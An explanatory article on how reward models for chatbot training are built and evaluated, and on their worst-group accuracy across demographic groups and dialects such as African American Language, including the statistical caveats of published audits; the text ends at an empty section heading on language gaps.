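# Worst-Group Performance of Reward Models and Preference Classifiers

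## What is a reward model, and what does worst-group performance measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on large collections of human judgments, then use the scores to train the chatbots. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A preference classifier takes two responses to the same prompt and predicts which one people would prefer. A reward model can be used as a preference classifier by scoring both responses and picking the one with the higher score.

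Researchers usually grade reward models and preference classifiers by accuracy, the share of new comparisons on which the model picks the same response as the human judge. Worst-group performance is accuracy on the part of the data where the model is least accurate, which might be text in one dialect, one kind of question, or the judgments of one set of people. A model can be right on more than 80% of all comparisons but do little better than chance on one of these parts.

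### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the usual practice, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a language model that already follows instructions writes two answers to each prompt, and a human labeller picks one. There are many variations on this. For example, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that a prompted language model can label the pairs instead of a person. Developers can also sample more than two responses, mark the best as chosen, and mark either a random one of the rest or the lowest-ranked one as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compares these two ways of picking the rejected response.

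In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA researchers documented a full pipeline of this kind. They assembled 82,000 pairs, about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgments. The HelpSteer3 labellers had rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers discarded pairs rated 0. They also created pairs in which a stronger language model wrote the bad response and a weaker one wrote the good response, because bad responses from a weak model would have been too easy to spot. To make the stronger model answer badly, they gave it a slightly off-topic rewrite of the prompt.

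To turn a language model into a reward model, developers make a small change at the output end. A language model computes a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and normally uses that vector to predict the next token. For a reward model, developers keep only the final layer's vector for the last token, called the hidden representation, and pass it through a small added layer called the reward head. The head is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. NVIDIA's team put a linear head on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters.

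Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$, given the prompt $x$, depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

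$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

*OR Else* (2026) calculates that when the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and training on such pairs raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

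Developers minimise the mean of this loss over all pairs. This is average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Every pair has the same weight, so a group with a tenth of the pairs gets a tenth of the total weight.

The loss does not fix the zero point of the scale. Adding 5 to every score leaves every gap the same, as Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The shift can also differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding 5 to all scores for one prompt and subtracting 3 from all scores for another would not change the loss.

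### What developers do with the score

The main use is training the policy, the language model that will eventually talk to users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

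Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without such a penalty, the policy may produce text unlike anything in the preference data, where the scores mean little. NVIDIA's team dropped the KL term and limited this risk in other ways, including using a large reward model and prompts from the reward model's training set. For each prompt, the team sampled eight responses, subtracted their mean score from each score and divided by the standard deviation, so the policy learned only from how each response compared with the other seven.

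Reward models also rank answers. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses to a user's prompt and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. To filter training data, developers generate ten to thirty or more responses per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tune the language model on them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. It uses $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ as the score. The trained language model is its own implicit reward model, so researchers can measure its accuracy on preference pairs as they would for any other reward model.

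A linear head is no longer the only design in serious use. For the successor system, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA switched to a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before scoring and ranking them.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is a subset of the preference data. One common way to define groups is by who judged the pairs. For example, all the pairs labelled by people from one country could form a group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) discuss groups of this kind, including demographics, ethnicities and company teams, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Another common way is by the form of the text, such as grouping all pairs in African American English.

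Researchers can also group examples by prompt type. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, has four categories. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model scored 98.6% on Chat but 89.7% on Chat Hard. Its overall score of 95.2% is the unweighted mean of its four category scores.

The remaining kind of group is defined by whether a shortcut agrees with the label, rather than by the labellers or the language. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in most training pairs without being the reason for it. Length is the usual example. If labellers chose the longer response in most pairs, the pairs in which they chose the shorter one form a group, and a model that has learned to reward length will do badly on that group.

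With groups in hand the measures are simple. Write $A_g$ for the accuracy on group $g$, and $n_g$ for its number of pairs out of $n$:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} A_g, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g$$

The worst group need not be the smallest. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses "majority" and "minority" to describe a group's number of training examples, and "worst" for the group with the lowest test accuracy. The smallest group is often also the worst, but a model's accuracy can easily be lower on a large group of hard prompts than on a small group of easy ones.

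The measure came to preference data from image and text classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) took three classification tasks in which an attribute of the input correlated with the label in the training data, and defined a group for each combination of label and attribute. In Waterbirds, a dataset they built for this purpose, the label is the kind of bird and the attribute is the background. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can classify most of the images correctly from the background alone. The researchers trained standard networks on the average loss and measured the following on test data.

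| Dataset and task | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: kind of bird | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA: hair colour | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | Entailment with a negation word, 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on even their worst group in the training data, so nobody would have noticed a problem from the training figures. Sagawa and colleagues then studied group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the mean loss.

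This scheme must be adapted to fit preferences. Unlike a photograph's label, a preference label records which of two responses won. The attribute must therefore also be a relation between the two responses, such as which one is longer, and the groups become "the longer one won" and "the shorter one won". Grouping by labeller departs further from the original scheme, because the valid label can depend on who gives it. A waterbird on the wrong background in Waterbirds is still a waterbird to every labeller, but two labellers from different countries may rank the same two responses in opposite orders and both give valid labels.

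### Level shifts

A reward model can be equally accurate on two groups and still score them differently. Suppose it rates every answer in African American English one point below the same answer in Standard American English. It ranks the answers within each dialect in the same order, so its accuracy is the same for both. The one-point difference is a level shift, which is a difference in the scores of equivalent texts from different groups.

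How much a level shift matters depends on how the reward model is used. In policy training, an offset that comes from the prompt alone cancels out because all candidate answers share it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. NVIDIA's subtraction of the mean also removes such an offset. But if the offset depends on the answer, a policy that could write in either dialect would gain a point each time it avoided African American English.

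Adding the same offset to every answer's score for a prompt can change which answers survive filtering across prompts. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. If a developer keeps the five best answers overall, instead of the best answer to each prompt, two come from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best answer scores 0.6. Adding 0.2 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would raise its best answer to 0.8, enough to be kept, without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. If the prompts whose answers are dropped this way come mostly from one dialect, the fine-tuning data will contain less of that dialect, and worst-group accuracy will not reflect this.

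### The sampling error of one group's accuracy

A test set might have 900 pairs from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. A reward model that is right on 85% of the majority pairs and 55% of the minority pairs gets 765 + 55 = 820 of the 1,000 pairs right, an average accuracy of 82%. If its accuracy on the minority pairs fell to 45%, which is worse than chance, the average would drop by only one percentage point.

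The minority figure rests on only 100 pairs, though. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.098$$

The minority accuracy is 55%, plus or minus about 10 points, so the true value could easily be 50%, which is what pure guessing would give. The majority figure has a margin of about 2 points. There is almost certainly some gap between the groups, since the 30-point difference is three times its margin of error, but the true gap could be nearer 20 points or nearer 40. Reducing the minority margin to 5 points would take 400 minority pairs, and reducing it to 3 would take about 1,000. If a new training method raises minority accuracy from 55% to 62% on 100 pairs, the whole rise may be due to chance.

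Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be lower than the true value because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If a reward model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups of 100 pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 74% on average. This spurious gap grows when there are more groups or when the groups are smaller. A worst-group figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of groups and the size of the worst one.

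### Three causes of a gap

A real gap can have three causes. Members of the group may disagree with everyone else about which responses are better, so a model that fits the pooled labels is wrong for them. The group may have supplied too few pairs for the model to learn what its members like or how their language works. Or the model may rely on a shortcut, a cue that holds for most pairs but is misleading for the rest.

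All of these are fairly common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under time pressure and in a cultural context, on which reasonable people may differ. Ramesh and colleagues list imbalanced data, and groups that are simply harder to learn, among the likely sources of group disparities. Reward models also often favour longer answers that are no more helpful, which *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites as a typical case.

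These causes can also occur together. The network does poorly on waterbirds on land both because it uses the background as a shortcut and because only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes the same problem for preferences, where several reward functions fit limited data equally well but only one of them is what people wanted. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models sometimes treat group membership itself, such as gender or race, as a predictor of the label, so low accuracy for a demographic group doesn't prove that its members hold unusual preferences.

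The remedy for the 55% in the worked example depends on its cause. If there is too little minority data, another few thousand minority pairs should raise the figure with little harm to other groups' results. If the model relies on a shortcut, pairs gathered in the usual way will mostly repeat the misleading correlation, so the team needs pairs in which the cue doesn't match the label. If the minority wants different answers to the same prompts, more data cannot make a single score agree with both sides. The developers then have to decide whose preferences the score should follow, or give the model the group as an input.

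## How well do reward models agree with different groups of people?

To measure a reward model's accuracy for a group of people, researchers need to know who made each judgment, and few preference datasets record this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, had them talk to 21 chatbots in late 2023, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

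Each participant held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something that people around them disagree about. They wrote the opening prompt, saw answers from up to four chatbots, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The highest-rated chatbot then continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two answers from it. The researchers told the chatbots to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. In total, participants rated 68,371 answers in 8,011 conversations.

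The sample is broad but uneven. In the UK and the US, the researchers recruited 300 people per country to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited the rest through 33 country-specific studies. All participants spoke English, and the full sample leans white, Western and educated. It includes 711 non-religious people and 458 Christians, but only 5 Hindus and 3 Sikhs.

### An audit of nine reward models

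Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran nine open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on these conversations. They turned the ratings into pairs. For two answers $a_i$ and $a_j$ to a prompt $x$ from participant $u$, the human label $y$ is 1 if the participant rated $a_i$ higher and 0 otherwise. The reward model's label $\hat y$ is 1 if it scored $a_i$ higher and 0 otherwise. The agreement rate for group $s$, and the agreement disparity for an attribute such as religion, are

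$$\alpha(s) = \frac{1}{Z_s}\sum_{u \in U_s}\sum_{x \in X_u}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big[y_{u,x}^{(i,j)} = \hat y_{x}^{(i,j)}\big], \qquad \Delta = \max_{s,s'}\,|\alpha(s)-\alpha(s')|$$

Here $U_s$ is the set of participants in the group, $X_u$ the prompts that participant $u$ wrote, and $Z_s$ the group's total number of pairs. The agreement rate is ordinary group accuracy, with the participants' own ratings as labels.

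Comparing answers in pairs removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. African participants gave an average rating of 71.3 and Middle Eastern participants 60.8, but this difference doesn't affect which answer in a pair each person rated higher. The formula handles ties crudely, counting two equal ratings as a preference for the second answer.

Li and colleagues computed the disparity for nine attributes. They also ran a Pearson chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if group membership made no difference.

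| Attribute | Agreement disparity across the nine models (points) | Models with p < 0.05 | Participants in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 | 3 (Sikh) |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 | 5 (basic) |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 | 8 (Indigenous) |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 | 43 (Middle East) |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 | 21 (widowed) |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 | 3 (some primary school) |
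| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 | 20 (non-binary) |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 | 95 (65 or older) |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 | 43 (unemployed, not seeking work) |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally unfair across demographic groups, especially by location, ethnicity and religion. They suggest this may be because paid labellers are unevenly distributed around the world. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b started from the same language model but had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points, so training data probably matters too.

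A wide gap in this table can be weak evidence. For ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the gap by English proficiency was 8.4 points but not significant (p = 0.09). Its gap by location was only 5.6 points but had a far lower p-value (about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰), because the groups differ in size.

The audit also doesn't show that groups disagree with each other. Two groups could want opposite things and agree with a reward model equally often. Before their conversations, participants rated how important various qualities of an answer were to them, and the most statistically significant difference in these ratings was between genders, on safety (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶). Yet gender had some of the smallest agreement gaps. One possible reason is Kirk and colleagues' finding that what people said they valued correlated only weakly with how they judged actual answers.

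### How much of the gap is chance?

Noise widens the agreement disparity for the same reason that it lowers measured worst-group accuracy. If ten groups have 100 pairs each and a true agreement of 70%, each measured rate has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed measurements are on average 3.08 standard errors apart, so the expected disparity is

$$3.08 \times 4.6 \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

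even though the reward model treats all ten groups alike.

The groups in the PRISM dataset vary widely in size. The three Sikh participants supplied roughly 140 pairs, and the non-religious participants supplied roughly 32,000. If true agreement were the same in all ten religious categories, chance alone would still produce a gap of about 7 points, given the estimated size of each group. For the nine locations, where the smallest group has 43 people, chance would produce a gap of only about 2 points.

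These estimates assume that every pair is an independent observation, but the pairs are not fully independent. The six pairs from an opening prompt come from only four ratings, and a typical participant supplied about 40 pairs, which all reflect that person's tastes. By a standard approximation, this multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between agreement outcomes for the same person. The chi-squared test that Li and colleagues used assumes $\rho$ is zero. If $\rho$ were only 0.075, the variance would be about four times as large, and the chance gaps would double to about 14 points for religion and 4 for location.

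Under that assumption, most of the religion gaps are hard to distinguish from noise. Only three of the nine are above 14 points, and the largest is 16.1. The chi-squared statistics would fall to a quarter of their size, and the p-value for the strongest religion result, from RM-Mistral-7B, would rise from about 10⁻⁹ to about 0.08. The same model's p-value for location would still be below 0.001. Eight of the nine location gaps are between 5.1 and 8.1 points, all larger than the average gap expected by chance.

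The finding that agreement varies by location is therefore fairly reliable. The finding for ethnicity probably is too, although it isn't fully separate evidence, since many of the 117 Black participants are presumably among the 114 from Africa. The data don't support reliable conclusions about Sikhs, Hindus or followers of folk religions. There were only three Sikh participants, so if one agreed with the model 30 points less often than the other two, that person would lower the group's rate by 10 points.

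### Different questions and inconsistent raters

A gap between regions that is too large to be chance could still come from differences in what participants asked about, rather than from the reward model having learned one region's tastes. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some identity groups raised certain topics more often than others, though people of many backgrounds wrote about every topic. If a group asks more often about subjects on which reward models are inaccurate, its agreement rate will be lower, even if its members would rank any given set of answers just as everyone else does. The best way to rule this out is to have all groups rate the same answers, but in the PRISM dataset each participant wrote their own prompts and rated the answers to them.

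People also disagree with themselves. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a 100-point slider adds noise to each person's ratings. The problem is probably worst in the later turns, where both answers come from the same chatbot and their ratings are closer together. Let $a$ be the rate at which a reward model agrees with people's settled preferences, and let $q$ be the chance that a recorded rating reflects the settled preference. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured agreement is

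$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With $a$ at 80%, a group whose ratings are 95% reliable would show 77% agreement, and a group whose ratings are 85% reliable would show 71%. That six-point gap is as large as most of the location gaps in the audit, and it would arise even if the reward model served both groups equally well. An audit could check for this by having some participants rate the same answers twice, then comparing each group's agreement with the reward model to how consistently its members repeat their own ratings. Without this check, the location gaps could come from differences in taste, questions or reliability.

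### Scores for text in a group's voice

A reward model could rank answers exactly as Muslim participants do and still give low scores to answers that sound like a Muslim wrote them. Li and colleagues tested the scores separately from the rankings. They took questions from DEBATunE, a collection of 710 controversial topics such as whether to legalise internet gambling. They told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a member of a given group and answer in at most 50 words. A reward model then scored the answers.

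Answers in a non-religious voice averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 in a Muslim voice and −7.23 in a Buddhist voice. Answers in a non-binary voice averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for men and −5.47 for women. By location, the United States had the highest average (−5.30) and Latin America the lowest (−6.10). The differences by marital status were not significant.

Each group's answers responded to the same questions, so the test is good evidence of level shifts that depend on the answer, which policy training does not cancel out. The shift between answers GPT-4o wrote in a Muslim voice and those it wrote in a non-religious voice is about 0.75 points.

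The test is much weaker evidence about real people's views, because GPT-4o wrote every answer. The instruction to adopt an identity may have lowered some of the scores. The non-religious answers scored highest of the ten religious categories, but still about a point below answers written as a full-time worker (−5.28) or a native English speaker (−5.08). A non-religious person's opinion of internet gambling shouldn't be very different from a full-time worker's. Perhaps GPT-4o brought religion into answers where it was irrelevant, which lowered the scores.

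Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, give a further reason to doubt role-played answers. They brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset after two years to compare four language models, and had GPT-4o play each of these people in a copy of the experiment. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but on individual judgments they agreed with the participants far less than the participants agreed with themselves. They also raised different topics from the real people and were much more alike. GPT-4o had participants' profiles in that experiment, whereas Li and colleagues gave it one attribute at a time. Li and colleagues then used such role-played answers to train a repair method called FaRM, so the same doubt applies to its training data.

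As a check, Li and colleagues also scored English versions of real institutions' public statements about civic values from seven countries. The average scores ranged from 0.65 for Australia to 2.24 for Italy. Using these statements avoids role-play by GPT-4o, but they differ in subject and genre. A coalition agreement, for example, reads differently from a health institute's report. The results of the two tests agreed only partly. European text scored well in both, but Canada had the second-lowest average among the institutional statements, while GPT-4o's "Northern America" answers had the second-highest average of ten locations.

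### Average scores for different fields

Another benchmark does not require all groups to answer the same questions. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that people from different groups ask different things and rarely mention who they are, so swapping "he" for "she" in a fixed prompt misses much of the problem. The study treated academic fields as occupational groups and collected 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the real abstract. The study assumed that the abstracts were equally good in all fields, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

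None of the eight reward models tested gave the same average score to abstracts from all eight fields. In each model, at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields had significantly different averages. With 16,000 abstracts, sampling error is not a concern, but the size of the effect varied a lot between models. The published F-statistics imply that field accounts for about 3% of the variance in ArmoRM's scores and about 18% in those of the most affected model, which is built on Mistral. The models often favored the same fields. Field averages from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward correlated above 0.8 with those from five of the other seven models, but at −0.74 with those from Eurus-RM-7b.

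These are differences in the overall level of scores between prompts, so they matter mainly when a developer filters answers across prompts. The benchmark contains no judgments by physicists or economists, so it can't show whether a reward model serves either group badly. The assumption of equal quality is also hard to check, because abstracts vary in length, notation and style across fields.

Song and colleagues also report that the best reward models are the fairest, but their measure does not support this because it changes when a constant is added to every score. The measure is the largest difference between two fields' averages, divided by the overall average. If the field averages run from 1 to 2 and the overall average is 1.5, the measure is 67%. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 9% without changing any ranking. One published value is −111.52% because that model's average score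 is negative, and the others run from 9.78% for ArmoRM to 262.89% for a Tulu model. Shifting or rescaling the scores does not change the F-statistic, and by that measure Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on RewardBench, was the second most unequal of the eight models.

### Survey opinions and stereotypes

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with public opinion. She took 493 multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from surveys by the Pew Research Center in the US, and had seven open reward models score every possible answer. A softmax, which turns a set of scores into proportions that add up to one, gave each model an "opinion distribution" $D_M(q)$ for each question $q$. She compared this with the distribution $D_G(q)$ of a group's actual answers:

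$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_M(q), D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, and $N$ is the number of choices. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model. In a similar comparison on the PRISM dataset, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the ranking of groups by how well a model agreed with them was fairly stable across models. On the survey questions, the rankings of 60 demographic groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the models agreed most with Southerners with less formal education. The order was most stable for income groups (0.91) and almost random for citizenship (0.05). On PRISM it was less stable, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

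Some of this ranking may come from the softmax. A reward model that gives the different answers similar scores will have a nearly flat distribution, which is closest to the distributions of divided groups. If the model is split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, a group that splits 55–45 gets a match of 0.95 and a group that splits 90–10 gets 0.60, although the model favours neither answer. This effect could explain the low ranks that Elle found for people with more extreme political views and for some religious groups, if those groups are more united in their answers. Comparing each group's most common answer with the model's highest-scoring one would help to separate this effect from real disagreement between the model and the group. Even then, the scores would be for survey options, which look very little like the chatbot responses that reward models learn from.

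Elle also ran two tests of stereotypes, treating the answer each model scored highest as its choice. In BBQ, a typical item describes two people of different religions near a crime and asks who was responsible, sometimes with a sentence that gives the answer. The options are a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one and "unknown". In StereoSet, the options are a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence.

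The seven models had no bias in common. UltraRM did well on BBQ, but on StereoSet it chose the stereotype more often than the opposite for every demographic group. Beaver never chose "unknown" on BBQ. With that option removed, it picked the stereotyped answer about 55% of the time and the correct answer 45%, which seems to reflect poor reading comprehension at least as much as prejudice. Because the options in each item compete directly, these results show that a reward model can systematically score stereotyped text higher, but they don't measure how often people in those groups would agree with its choices between ordinary answers.

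Finally, Elle tested whether describing a group in the prompt would bring a reward model closer to that group's opinions. She tried a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question and answer stating the group's defining attribute. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target groups better without the added text. Describing the group was therefore not enough to make these reward models follow its preferences, at least for models never trained on judgments labelled by group.

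## How does performance change with dialect and language?

A controlled comparison is easier across dialects and languages than in the PRISM dataset, where participants asked different questions. Researchers can translate a preference pair and check whether a reward model prefers the same response in both versions, as it should if the translation keeps the meaning. This design leaves out real disagreement between groups and measures how well the model handles a less familiar form of text. Its main weakness is that the translation may change the meaning.

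### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), their preferred term for African American English. They took 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench and removed those containing code, which left 1,843. Two rule-based programs then translated every prompt and response into AAL. VALUE applies ten grammar rules, which turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" PhonATe applies ten rules that respell words to match pronunciation. Mire and colleagues assumed that the better response in mainstream English was still better in AAL.

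All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL version. The drop averaged 4 points and ranged from 1 to 7. The drop was significant for 12 models under McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that a model gets right in one dialect and wrong in the other. The most accurate model, InternLM2-20B, fell from 89% to about 85%.

Some of the reversals matter for safety. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for the partner's PIN, one model ranked a refusal above an answer that gave the number, but it reversed this ranking in AAL. For another prompt, which was identical in both dialects and asked where to have a sick dog put down, the model preferred a sympathetic reply that suggested a vet when the replies were in mainstream English, but a flat refusal when they were in AAL.

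Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models do worse on African American Language (AAL) partly because preference datasets contain little of it. The gap would then reflect too little data rather than disagreement over which response is better, although no AAL speakers judged the translated pairs.

### Are the scores lower too?

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same text in the two dialects. On the translated RewardBench answers, every model scored the mainstream English versions higher on average. The difference ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with a mean of 0.68.

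The result was very different on 2,365 human-written pairs. Most paired a tweet in AAL with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine to the AAL versions, and two to neither. The mean effect was −0.07, slightly in favour of AAL.

Part of the large effect on RewardBench probably comes from the translation programs. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated PhonATe's translations of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The respellings look stranger in RewardBench answers, which are more formal than social media posts. For example, in an offer to read someone's blood test results, "upload" became "uploat". A reward model that penalises spelling mistakes would mark this answer down regardless of what it had learned about AAL.

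The two datasets also differ in which text is the translation: the AAL text in RewardBench, and the mainstream English text in the human-written pairs. A reward model that slightly preferred original text to translations would favour mainstream English on RewardBench and AAL on the human-written pairs, which is roughly what happened.

The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because tweets look little like chatbot answers and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt. The three strongest preferences for AAL (−0.44 to −0.65) came from language models trained with DPO, which have no reward head. Among the 12 models that do have one, five favoured mainstream English, five favoured AAL and two favoured neither. So it is unclear whether reward models give natural AAL lower scores.

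The drop in accuracy is less vulnerable to this problem, because both responses in a pair go through the same programs. But awkward text could make any pair harder to rank. Adding a similar number of misspellings to the mainstream pairs and measuring the fall in accuracy would show how much of the 4-point drop is due to the dialect.

As a further check, the researchers correlated the reward scores with a classifier's estimate of how closely each text resembles AAL. On the human-written text, the correlation was negative for nine models and positive for eight. This measure compares texts with different content, so it can contradict the paired comparison. For example, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored mainstream versions of RewardBench answers higher on average, yet its scores on the same data rose with resemblance to AAL (r = 0.26).

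### Replies in the user's own dialect

Mire and colleagues found that reward models preferred answers in mainstream English almost as strongly when the prompt was in African American Language (AAL) as when it was in mainstream English. They paired each prompt with the same answer in both dialects. For AAL prompts, every model scored the mainstream answer higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 and a mean of 0.57. For mainstream prompts, the mean effect size was 0.62.

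Because this level shift depends on the answer, a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer everyone in mainstream English. But the test used the machine translations, so the shift for natural AAL could be much smaller.

Some AAL speakers may prefer replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), who found that AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A large score gap between the dialects therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is failing AAL speakers, but the drop in accuracy is a failure whichever dialect they prefer, provided the labels are right.

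### A bias that changes direction

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, which also covers tokenizers, gradients and hidden representations, found no consistent preference for mainstream English among ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The experiment used ReDial, a set of reasoning problems in both AAL and mainstream English. Each model scored the correct answer $y$ to a problem twice, once after each version of the question:

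$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{mainstream}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAL}}, y)$$

The average difference was significantly different from zero for eight of the ten models. But the effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations in the pooled results for each task, and every model's preference changed direction between tasks. Averaged over the models, scores were higher after the mainstream question for algorithm problems (+0.43) and higher after the AAL question for logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14). The difference for mathematics was not significant. The models use different score scales, so those with the widest scales have the most influence on these averages.

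Further tuning could also reverse the preference. Among the reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, the average difference was +0.41 for one built on the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 for one built on the instruction-tuned version.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two groups differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is a poor answer to the question in any dialect. The result is good evidence that reward models don't always penalise dialect words, but only weak evidence that they favour them.

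The two studies look contradictory, but they changed different parts of the conversation.

| Test | What changes dialect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, translated RewardBench | The answer | All 17 models favour mainstream English, with effects of 0.34 to 0.96 |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | The whole text, with no prompt | 6 models favour mainstream English, 9 favour AAL, 2 favour neither |
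| Yang, ReDial | The question | Direction varies by task, with effects of at most 0.25 |
| Yang, single tokens | A one-word answer, with different meanings | Dialect tokens score higher |

Reward model scores can depend strongly on the dialect of the answer but hardly at all on the dialect of the question. Mire and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since changing the prompt's dialect moved the mean effect only from 0.62 to 0.57. Yang's small, unstable differences are also what one would expect if only the question's dialect changes.

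A score shift that comes from the question alone matters only for filtering across prompts. Yang scored one answer per question, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the shift is the same for every answer.

### The accuracy gap between languages

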